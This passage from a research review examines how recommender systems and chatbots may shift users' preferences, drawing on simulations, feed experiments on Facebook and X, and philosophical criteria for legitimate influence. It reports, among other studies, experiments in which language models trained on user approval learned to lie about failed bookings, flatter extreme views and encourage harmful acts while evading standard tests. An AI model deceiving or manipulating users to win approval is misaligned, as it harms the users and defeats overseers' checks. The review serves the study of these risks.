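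The training records probably explain part of this. Half the sequences came from a recommender that showed the evenly mixed slate 80% of the time and a slate concentrated on one kind of content otherwise. The other half came from one that chose at random among such concentrated slates. Neither recommender was trained to maximize engagement, so the network had to extrapolate how users would respond to a feed that kept pushing them in one direction. The records contained far more evidence about the effects of a random feed, which the network predicted well. A platform's own records might be better if they cover many different recommenders, or worse if every past recommender pushed users the same way.

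### What the choice rule has to carry

The method needs the choice rule to separate preferences from picks. Suppose a user picks sport half the time from an even mix of sport and news. The network might assign a high probability to the user being indifferent between the two, or equal probabilities to the user being a devoted sports fan and a devoted news reader. Both beliefs predict the next pick equally well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs can fit the same choices, but found this was not a problem in their experiments, where the form of the network's output favored reasonable answers.

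They also tested a rule with the wrong values of β. Moderate errors did little harm, larger ones did more, and the wrong rule predicted picks less accurately. Since a platform can observe picks, it could compare rules by how well they predict them and keep the most accurate. But a rule can predict picks well and still lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. If people tend to click whatever is at the top of the page and the rule ignores position, the method will attribute those clicks to preference and report a preference shift whenever the layout changes.

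Even with the right rule, a "preference" here is only whatever explains the user's current choices. The researchers list this as a limitation and add that they expect real users' preferences to depend on beliefs about the world too, which might take far more data to capture.

### Penalizing change and removing the incentive

A path-specific objective makes the agent ignore what it would gain by changing preferences. The penalized recommender still counts that gain but subtracts a penalty. With equal weights, the penalty outweighed the gain in this simulation. But if the weight on each reference were less than about 0.18 times the weight on actual engagement, the manipulative recommender would score higher than the penalized one, based on the figures above. The same could happen at equal weights on a platform where manipulation increased engagement more.

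As Carey pointed out, a penalty of this kind also gives the recommender an incentive to keep users' preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues recognize this danger and say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. Using a random feed as the reference weakens the incentive where preferences would have changed anyway, but not where they would have changed for reasons a random feed doesn't capture, such as a new friend.

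In return, the penalty covers side effects, which a path-specific objective does not address. The myopic recommender in the simulation had no incentive to plan preference shifts in its users, but it caused them anyway, and the summed score detected them.

*Constructive Alignment* replaces the penalty with a limit. At each step it measures the gap between the average preferences expected under the recommender and those expected under a baseline policy. It rules out a recommender, however much engagement it produces, if the gap exceeds a fixed amount at any step or the gaps add up to more than a fixed total. Because the limit applies to averages, a feed that was equally likely to push a user to the left or to the right could pass by leaving the expected preference unchanged. The paper treats the choice of baseline as a value judgment. For an educational system it suggests comparison with a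 human tutor, and it considers a baseline of no intervention inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. The paper reports no experiments.

### Other accounts of how preferences move

The simulated users follow one theory of preference change, and other theories lead to different conclusions about both recommenders and penalties. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Preferences p and items q are again directions, and after the user consumes an item, p becomes

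p + η (p·q) q,

rescaled to its original length. The number η sets how impressionable the user is.

Under this rule, a recommender can easily please a user by finding one item they like slightly and showing it forever. By the formula, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between p and q by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 80° away from an item, and so barely likes it, is about 40° away after 20 showings and 7° away after 40. The recommender can therefore score nearly as well as possible while learning almost nothing about the user. If it shows each user the best match from a limited catalog, people with different tastes come to prefer the same items, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

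Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose rewarding the recommender for keeping preferences close to where they started. Always showing the closest item fails because the user's preferences gradually move to it, but mixing items can work. If a user's taste lies midway between two items, 30° from each, showing each at random half the time makes their pulls cancel on average. Dean and Morgenstern show how to compute suitable proportions for larger catalogs, provided that the content is varied enough and users become less impressionable over time. The recommender must also know the user's initial preferences, which it can in principle recover from noiseless ratings of sufficiently varied items. This goal in effect treats initial preferences as the only safe reference.

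Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, start from effects that psychologists have measured. They build a simple model of each:

- *Mere exposure*: people come to like what they see often. Preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown.
- *Operant conditioning*: people turn towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that is worse.
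- *Hedonic adaptation*: satisfaction returns to a personal baseline, whatever the recommender shows.

Evidence is mixed on whether exposure makes people like something more. In one experiment the researchers cite, each extra viewing of a product's proportions raised its rated attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute. In simulation, a recommender that always shows the best-scoring item makes a mere-exposure user settle on a single item, but sends an operant-conditioning user through cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest that their model may be at fault.

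They criticize the 2022 simulation for borrowing a theory of chosen preferences without showing that it applies to people using recommenders. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers.) The criticism applies more to the test than to the method, since the network learns from records how preferences change and doesn't need the theory. But Carroll and colleagues tested the network on simulated users who follow one theory, and it is unknown whether it would do as well with users who follow the others.

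In these models, a random feed is also a doubtful substitute for having no recommender. Under mere exposure, random recommendations pull a user towards the average of all content, until the user has hardly any strong tastes. Hązła and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under the rule Dean and Morgenstern use, showing everyone the same randomly chosen content eventually splits a population into two opposite camps. A recommender judged against a random feed could therefore polarize its users and still count as safe. The random feed is harmless as a reference only under pure hedonic adaptation, because then no feed makes any difference. Besides, people without a recommender search, ask friends and return to what they know, rather than consuming random content.

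Curmei and colleagues also show that a platform that measures only engagement and variety could miss shifts in its users' preferences, because a recommender that causes those shifts can score well on both. They built a recommender designed to keep preferences changing, which shows users only content in the direction their preferences have just shifted. When preferences are fixed, it does worse than a standard method that makes the best possible trade-off between engagement and variety. When users come to like what they are shown, known as the mere-exposure effect, it beats that method on both measures, because users whose preferences keep changing consume more kinds of content and like each kind as they encounter it.

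More recent simulations give users more complex behavior. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate users. When the recommender offered only action and horror films, 50 simulated users tended to rate those genres higher as they scrolled, especially after more than 20 pages, and to rate very different genres lower. The paper says this result needs further validation. The language models may simply be reproducing the exposure effect because they have read about it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who limit the drift in their own opinions by sometimes ignoring recommendations.

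### Work with real user data

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart on a real platform. It fits a model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million Netflix users in the United States. As in the 2022 method, a network summarizes each person's history as a current preference state, and a logit rule turns that state into choices. The rule adds a bonus for titles that the homepage recommends, so that the effect of prominence isn't attributed to taste. This matters because, by the paper's estimate, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. Users in this model can also watch nothing, whereas those in the 2022 simulation always had to pick something.

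The researchers tested the model against an experiment that changed how often the homepage showed certain categories of title. The model's predictions of where viewing would move had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. They then simulated other recommenders and estimated that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and popularity-based recommendations would reduce it by 12%.

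They measured engagement and the diversity of viewing in these simulations, but not how viewers' tastes would change. A natural next step would be to run the model forward for months under each recommender and compare the preference states. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because the model computes those states from what people watched. A viewer who merely accepted what the homepage offered could appear to have acquired a taste for it.

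Changes in behavior can easily be mistaken for changes in preference. *MEMOIR* (2026), which presents a recommender designed for changing tastes, measures "preference drift" in Amazon reviews of electronics, clothing, shoes and jewelry. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mix of categories a user reviewed changed by 0.795 on average from one period to the next, and the typical user reviewed only new items in each period. The paper takes this as evidence that most users' preferences evolve. But someone who buys headphones in March and a watch in April may have wanted both all along, and few people would buy the same headphones again a month later. The figures also don't separate Amazon's influence on customers from other influences.

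A platform's representation of a user can also change while the user's preferences stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models the user's latent preference separately from the representation the platform has learned. An intervention that prompts new behavior may lead the platform to update its representation and recommend different videos afterward. A designer who inferred preferences from the recommendations would mistake that update for a change in the user.

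In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at Meta, design recommenders that balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content as users' interests change. In film-recommendation simulations built partly from real data, their policies did better than the alternatives at raising clicks while reducing harm. Because the policies target harmful consumption rather than preference shift itself, the designer has to specify what is harmful but doesn't need a reference for how preferences would otherwise have developed.

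None of these studies predicts how a new recommender would shift real people's preferences and then checks the prediction. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) provides a small dataset that could be used for such a test. People rated a series of items that a learning algorithm chose for them, and the researchers published the full sequences of recommendations and ratings. Even in a short session, the ratings did not fit the usual assumption of fixed preferences, and preferences moved differently in light and heavy users. Ratings are only feedback, not a direct measure of what people want, but a researcher could train a preference model on sequences from some algorithms and test whether it predicts the ratings people gave under another.

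## What has been measured in recommender systems, language models and people

Russell's claim about social media is true only if the system changed what people want, its training rewarded that change, and it learned to exploit the reward. Researchers have evidence on all three conditions, but rarely from the same study. Experiments on people mostly test whether a feed or a chatbot changed them. Experiments that train a model can test whether it learns to exploit a reward, but their users are usually simulated, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study.

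### The dispute over Russell's claim

In 2021, zdgroff asked forum users for evidence that algorithms were already changing people's preferences. They replied with a video about YouTube and radicalization and anecdotes about people transformed by cable news, but no measurements. One of them, reallyeli, saw no evidence favoring Russell's explanation over the simpler one that extreme content attracts clicks and radicalizes people as a side effect.

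zdgroff still doubted that the gains from changing people were large enough to matter, since a system would have to recommend many videos to change anyone. If that was wrong, zdgroff wrote, people were much more vulnerable to current algorithms than they seemed.

zdgroff suggested exposing one group of people to a recommender, keeping another group away from it, and then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. reallyeli objected that this could reveal a change but not the reason the algorithm caused it. A better test would let the algorithm choose between an item that many people click on and one that fewer people click on but that polarizes those who do. An algorithm that chose the polarizing item would be giving up clicks now, presumably for the sake of later ones. reallyeli was unsure whether such an item exists. The test also requires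 control over a platform's algorithm, which outside researchers rarely have.

Another participant noted that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Its method can plan ahead, which is one of the conditions Russell's argument depends on. The participant couldn't tell whether a myopic method would have done as well.

### Ratings that follow the recommendation

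*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two of which asked people to rate television programs immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved towards the rating that a recommender had presented, and the shift was proportional to how far the researchers had altered that rating. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so people were not just responding to seeing a number.

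Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that people construct their preferences when asked and use the recommendation as an anchor. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* treats the same effect as an error in the ratings. It tests an algorithm that corrects ratings afterward and finds this approach very problematic, most likely because anchoring varies between users and items. It recommends preventing the error when users give their ratings. The two interpretations differ on whether the recommendation changed what people want or only the ratings they gave. Ratings given right after a program can't settle this, but data on what people chose to watch a month later might help.

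A recommender scored on accuracy would gain in either case. As an invented example, suppose it predicts four stars for a program that a viewer would have given three. If seeing the prediction moves the viewer's rating to three and a half, the error halves and the system looks more accurate than it is. The experiments therefore show that people respond in a way that training could reward, but they don't test whether a system would learn to exploit that response.

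### Experiments on feeds

Recorded clicks reflect both how the feed changes users and how users change the feed, so the strongest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds. Academics and Meta ran two of these during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's algorithm but lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, versus 53.7% in the control group.

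Two later studies of X did not involve the company. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users in 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, so some switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, left X's algorithm on but changed how many hostile political posts people saw. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of the signs down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra posts of this kind that matched the participant's own politics. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity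 in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

In the table, "s.d." stands for standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100 on which people rate how warmly they feel towards the opposing party.

| Experiment | People and duration | Attitudes | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | No significant change | Time on the platforms fell substantially |
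| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded posts | 23,377, 3 months | No measurable change on 8 measures | Less in total with like-minded posts, but more per post seen |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 1,206, 7 weeks | 0.12 s.d. more conservative | Rose by 0.14 s.d. |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | 3,759, 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727, 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer | No significant change |
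| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529, 1 week | 2.48 degrees colder | No significant change |

The people in the Meta experiments already used the platforms, so the algorithm might have changed them earlier. If that change lasted, removing the algorithm might have had no effect. The results on X fit this explanation, because switching the algorithm on shifted opinions but switching it off did not reverse the shift. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media. Users began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was off. Part of the lasting change may therefore be in which accounts people follow, and those accounts would keep supplying the same content even if people's outlook hadn't changed.

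The results for switching the algorithm on come from the 24% of participants who were using the chronological feed beforehand, even though the algorithmic feed was the default. Many of them had probably tried the algorithm and left it, so they may respond differently from other users. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is the size of the shift on X, so their experiment could have missed a slightly smaller one. The outcomes also differ. The shift on X was in views on policy and current events, while hostility towards the other party and party identification did not change measurably there either.

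People's political opinions can shift without a change in what they want. The participants on X ranked policy areas by priority, and those who switched to the algorithmic feed gave more weight to inflation, immigration and crime. A person who sees more reports of crime may rank it higher because they now think it is more common, while wanting safe streets as much as before. Warmth towards the other party seems closer to a preference, but it can also fall because someone has formed a new belief about that party's supporters. These experiments are therefore evidence about preferences only if changed information can't explain the results, and none of them was designed to rule that out.

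The evidence that a platform would gain from these changes is weaker still. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed both engagement and attitudes, but the feed could have caused each change separately. When Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram, people spent less time there, but their attitudes did not detectably change. This suggests that an algorithm can hold people's attention without changing their politics, unless it had already changed them and the effect persisted after it was removed.

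In the hostile-posts experiments, people's feelings changed in one week by amounts that Piccardi and colleagues equate to about three years of the trend in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, and the range of plausible values almost includes zero. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and marked 5.46% as favorites, compared with 4.48%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Posts classed as hostile attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts attracted more than other kinds. A system trained on engagement might therefore promote political posts, including hostile ones, without gaining anything from the hostility it caused.

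Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Russell's worry by building their own version of YouTube. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or politically slanted recommendations, using real videos. They found limited effects on views about policy across four experiments. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. The result is evidence against a rapid effect on most viewers, but Russell's argument concerns a system that has months to work on each person.

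These experiments set the ranking method in advance. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) let the rankings respond to what hundreds of participants did, and found more extremism and polarization when the rankings rewarded engagement and personalization. This is closer to a real platform's feedback loop. But a popularity ranking only reacts to its users and doesn't search for ways to change them, so the experiment can't show a system learning to exploit them.

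### Language models that learned to win approval

Williams and Carroll's 2024 training experiments do show a system learning this, though only with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users rated the latest version's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and training made the approved kinds of reply more likely. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

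| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking failed | Claim that it succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

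In the therapy and politics settings, the model got better ratings by endorsing what the user already wanted or believed. In the booking setting, it mainly gave the user a false belief. Only the advice setting rewarded something like a preference shift. In that setting, an undecided user became much more likely to go ahead, had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers wrote that last step into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic.

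The researchers also tested two ways to prevent the harm. Mixing in examples from standard safety training had little effect, even when these made up 75% of the data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to try to change what users wanted by talking them out of booking.

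Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the trained models. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the trained model's test scores were no different from the original model's. Average effects in experiments on people could similarly obscure large changes in a few users. If a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, a sixth of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out.

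The experiments provide little evidence about long horizons, because most conversations ended after one or two exchanges. The researchers tried up to ten and saw no clear increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training. They found similar behavior in a larger model, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, and cite a study by Wen and colleagues for evidence from people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. The models gained approval by changing evaluators' beliefs about an answer rather than their preferences.

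### People who talk to chatbots for weeks

Training a chatbot on people's first impressions may reward behavior that those people later tire of. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to chatbots that sought or avoided a personal relationship. The researchers controlled this with steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a behavior. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking version 11 percentage points more engaging. Its appeal then declined, and people preferred a moderate version to either extreme.

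According to the paper, the short-term preferences that developers typically train on systematically overestimate long-term approval. This resembles the clickbait example, in which a myopic system gains immediately from something that later lowers its score, so a longer horizon would weaken the incentive here. The result also counts against a simple version of the worry about companion chatbots, because people in this experiment did not enjoy the relationship-seeking behavior more with greater exposure to it.

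They might still come to prefer a chatbot to a person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measures this choice directly. In two of its experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became significantly more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They may have learned something by trying it, as Russell would learn about durian by tasting it. Learning that AI support is better can't be the whole explanation, because according to the paper's full title, it shifts preferences even when it is not better. But people might also have learned, for example, that talking to an AI is less awkward than they had expected.

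Participants made this choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect could have been brief. The researchers therefore ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day. They randomly assigned participants to personal topics, impersonal topics or open-ended conversation, which allows a comparison of their effects on later choices. An increase in such choices would also matter to a developer that trains on usage, because each one brings the user back. Finding out whether a chatbot trained that way would learn to encourage them would require an experiment on the training.

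Most long studies of chatbots don't measure changes in users' preferences. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks, and both their attraction to it and their willingness to confide in it declined. In a four-week study of ChatGPT, people who spent longer talking to it tended to be lonelier, to socialize less and to depend on it more emotionally. Someone who socializes less may have stopped wanting company or may want it as much as before. The loneliness suggests the second, because lonely people usually want more company than they have. The association also doesn't show whether the loneliness or the longer use came first, since lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer.

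### Three explanations for the same clicks

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* analyzes a campaign that a large Chinese video platform ran for about a week in 2022 to get its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of its users until each had received one. In a sample of 200,000 people, late-night use rose by 14.75% among those assigned to the campaign. It was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, although the platform had stopped promoting the clips.

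Luo, Yao and Zhang, who wrote the paper, think the campaign revealed a taste that users already had. The recommender had seldom shown these users celebrity videos, so it had never learned that they liked them. It learned this from their responses to the clips and changed their feeds. As evidence, they point out that recommendations increased most in categories popular with celebrity fans. Users also became more likely to watch whatever the system recommended, but this increase did not follow the same pattern, which counts against the idea that the clips advertised celebrity content. Use of live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender does not select, stayed the same.

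The evidence is consistent with the system having discovered an existing taste, but it doesn't rule out a new one. Over the following eight weeks, the share of celebrity entertainment in people's feeds rose by only 0.58%, while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.89%. That is odd if the system had discovered a liking for celebrities, and might instead reflect what people watch when they stay up late. A new taste for short videos at night would also leave live broadcasts unaffected. The researchers found the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They admit they can't fully rule out a general increase in people's willingness to engage.

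Suppose the platform showed one of these viewers no celebrity videos in March, and in June she clicks on half of those it shows her. Her taste may be revealed, meaning she would have clicked on half of them in March too. It may be learned, meaning she watched a few and discovered that she enjoys them. Or it may be induced, meaning repeated showings made her like something she would otherwise never have cared for. Her click record and the recommender's gain are the same in all three cases.

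Some experiments could narrow this down. If the platform had shown celebrity videos to a random sample of users in March, immediate clicks would have pointed to a revealed taste. Varying the number of showings might help separate learning from inducement, since people should need only a few videos to find out whether they like them, while the effect of mere exposure should keep growing. This test would be imperfect because some tastes take a long time to discover. The platform could also have frozen the recommender for half of the people in the campaign. If their late-night use had stayed high on an unchanged feed, that would have meant the people themselves had changed. zdgroff's proposal to place both groups in the same environment relies on the same idea.

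Click rates can change even when tastes stay the same. When Nyhan and colleagues made like-minded posts scarcer on Facebook, users engaged with a larger proportion of those they still saw. This may be because they had fewer to choose from, but an analyst who inferred preferences from that rate might conclude that they had come to want such posts more.

A survey wouldn't distinguish an induced taste from a long-standing one, because viewers with either would sincerely say that they like celebrity videos. If the survey displayed the platform's predicted rating beside each video, work by Adomavicius and colleagues suggests that viewers' answers would move towards that rating.

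## Which preference changes an agent may bring about

Even if a platform could prove that it had induced a viewer's taste for celebrity videos rather than merely revealed it, someone would still have to decide whether that was wrong. Teachers try to make pupils care about books, therapists try to weaken patients' attachment to harmful habits, and whole institutions shape preferences on purpose. *Constructive Alignment* mentions public health work against smoking and Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit.

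The formal remedies leave the designer to decide which preference changes to allow. A path-specific objective requires a list of delicate variables, and a penalty on preference shifts requires a set of safe shifts. If a tutor's designers list none of a pupil's preferences as delicate, the tutor may gain by making the pupil easier to please. Listing all of them would remove that incentive, but the tutor would then have no reason to interest the pupil in anything.

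### The same model for good and bad influence

The same mathematical model describes Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's nudge off the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right behavior. Suppose that the system should leave Bob alone but the trainer should nudge Diana, and that a larger model combines the two cases, starting at random in one or the other. Under an objective that depends only on rewards and transitions, the same behavior will be optimal in both cases, so the objective will be wrong about one of them.

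Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on the model leaving out what makes the two cases different. But they doubt that designers could ever get everything relevant out of people in the form of rewards, and they think it quite plausible that real systems would learn similar reward values for cases that call for opposite decisions. A designer can write separate objectives for Bob and Diana, but this is much harder for a social media feed, which may influence a user's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

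They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original reward function favors never showing him the content, while the one he would have after being converted favors always showing it. To choose between these policies, a designer needs a further test of which preference changes are acceptable.

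### What would have happened anyway

Natural preference evolution is attractive as a standard because the designer doesn't have to judge anyone's preferences. It also leaves people room to grow.

It is hard to see why the preferences a person would have had without the agent should have authority, since advertisers, friends and other companies' algorithms would have helped to form them. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept and whether they speak up for themselves.

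The natural evolution baseline is better suited to showing how much of a change the agent is responsible for than whether the change was an improvement. Bob and Diana would both have stayed as they were without the agent, so the baseline can't show whether either of them changed for the better.

### Endorsement after the change

People often learn what is good for them by trying it. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it left them better off. By this test, the trainer may nudge Diana because she is glad of it once she has energy.

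Converted Bob is glad too, but his approval comes from the influence it is supposed to justify. If an agent needed people's later endorsement, it would gain by making them endorse things easily.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raised this problem in 2022 and proposed a stricter condition, under which the person must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. This protects the original Bob, but it also seems to rule out nudging Diana, because she doesn't want the nudge while she is tired. However, the condition applies to a person's *global* utilities, which give some weight to what the person values at other times, and not just to what they value at that moment. This could allow Diana's nudge. Tired Diana might agree that her energetic self should have a say, while the original Bob might give no weight to a conspiracy theorist's opinion. The numbers in the model don't include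 this difference, so a designer would have to ask Diana and Bob how much weight they give their other selves.

### Preferences about preferences

When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, she expressed what philosophers call a *higher-order* preference, a preference about which motivations should guide her actions. Such preferences offer a standard that comes from the person rather than the designer. They could also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, since many people who don't want to exercise wish that they did.

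Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such preferences only indirectly. Its reward functions score actions and their outcomes, so Bob can object to the system showing him conspiracy content but not to becoming a different person. The researchers suggest letting a reward function also score the change from one reward function to another.

Preferences about preferences, or second-order preferences, can also change, which weakens this test. One could appeal to a still higher level, but that level could change too. The economist David George responded to this regress in 2001. As Carroll and colleagues summarize his argument, most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and even when second-order preferences change, one can still judge a person's welfare as long as the two levels don't change together.

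That may be a fair description of how people change when nobody is trying to change them. But an agent that must respect its user's current second-order preferences has a reason to change them along with the first-order ones. If it makes Bob a conspiracy theorist who also despises his old wish to avoid conspiracy theories, Bob no longer has a preference of either kind against the change. Requiring the agent to respect the second-order preferences Bob had at the start would prevent this, but it would also hold him to those preferences if he had good reasons to revise them. Russell's proposal to learn which processes of change people accept faces the same problem.

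### How the change comes about

Another approach is to judge a preference change by how it happens rather than by the preference that results. Ammann (2023) opens a series of posts with *Premise one*, which claims that human values are malleable, and goes on to argue that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not. Ammann borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures.

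In Ammann's examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and comes to love the music. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but in a cult that reveres it and uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. They end up with the same taste, but something clearly went wrong in Elsa's case, whatever one thinks of jazz. For Ammann, the difference is self-determination, because Daniel drove the process himself and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it at any point.

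This test avoids the main defect of later endorsement, because Elsa's sincere love of jazz does not excuse the cult. It also gives a better answer than the standard of natural evolution if Elsa would have joined the cult without any AI, because an assistant following that standard would have to leave her in the cult.

Ammann considers the third example, which involves a recommender system, neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A character named Finley has no view on jazz until a recommender supplies a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later is obsessed. Finley could have closed the app at any time, but never set out to appreciate jazz. The company also chose the videos largely for commercial reasons, and such platforms can exploit compulsive habits.

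The test also rules out some changes that almost everyone would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. One reader argued that being able to turn back at any moment can't be a requirement, because some good changes are like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann found this argument somewhat compelling but thought that giving up legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

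A designer could in principle build the test into an objective, because an objective can score the agent's whole history of actions and not just the resulting preferences. But the designer would have to define self-determination well enough that the agent could not find a way around it. For example, a recommender could leave Finley free to stop watching and still learn which videos make stopping unappealing.

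*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should not cause value change illegitimately or prevent legitimate change. A ban on influence would not include the second requirement. An assistant that kept Daniel away from concerts to preserve his present tastes would violate it, even though his tastes stayed the same.

### Weighing a person's different selves

Philosophers discussed whose preferences should count long before anyone asked the question about AI. Carroll and colleagues review several of their answers.

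Derek Parfit's present-aim theory gives priority to a person's present preferences. He contrasted it with a self-interest theory, which holds that people should put their long-term good ahead of their present wishes. Carroll and colleagues can't match the self-interest theory to any of their objectives, because the theory doesn't specify whose standard determines what is best. Parfit also doubted that evaluating a life from outside time could settle the matter, since people make every evaluation at a particular time.

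Krister Bykvist, in "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), argues that a person choosing between futures should consider how each self they might become would evaluate the world it would then live in, rather than rely on their preferences at any single moment. This suits an ordinary choice, such as whether to have children. But when an agent can shape those future selves, it matters whether their judgment deserves trust, and Carroll and colleagues question whether it does. Bykvist's approach would take into account the judgment of a Bob who lives happily among conspiracy theories because a system put him there.

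Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 2006 that people have no rational basis for making the largest decisions in life, because those decisions change the standards by which they would judge them. Paul later took a similar view. If they are right, there is no right set of preferences to judge such a choice by, and an agent can't find the answer by studying the person more closely.

Pettigrew's answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is that all of a person's selves count, each with a weight. The person should maximize a weighted average of their utilities. Applied to Bob, the proposal turns a philosophical dispute into a number. Let w be the weight on the original Bob and 1 − w the weight on converted Bob. For each step, doing nothing scores

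10w − 100(1 − w),

and showing conspiracy content scores

−100w + 100(1 − w).

Doing nothing is better only if w, the original Bob's weight, is greater than 200/310, or about 0.65. With equal weights, the system converts Bob. The threshold also depends on how strongly the converted Bob expresses himself. If the converted Bob doubled both of his numbers, the original Bob would need a weight of about 0.78 to avoid conversion.

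Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's framework a significant step forward but see several difficulties. The framework doesn't settle how to choose the weights for a long series of decisions. If the person sets them again for each decision, even reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans, and converted Bob would presumably set them in his own favor. Carroll and colleagues also question whether the weights are separate from the preferences. The original Bob's score of −100 may already include his opinion of how much a contented conspiracy theorist's happiness should matter, and the weights would then count that opinion twice.

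### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a criterion that doesn't require weights or a definition of legitimate influence. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π when the reward function R_θ scores every step. The policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could produce. Each version of the person must therefore consider the policy at least as good as having no agent. Pettigrew's test checks for agreement before and after a nudge, and this criterion extends it to policies with many steps.

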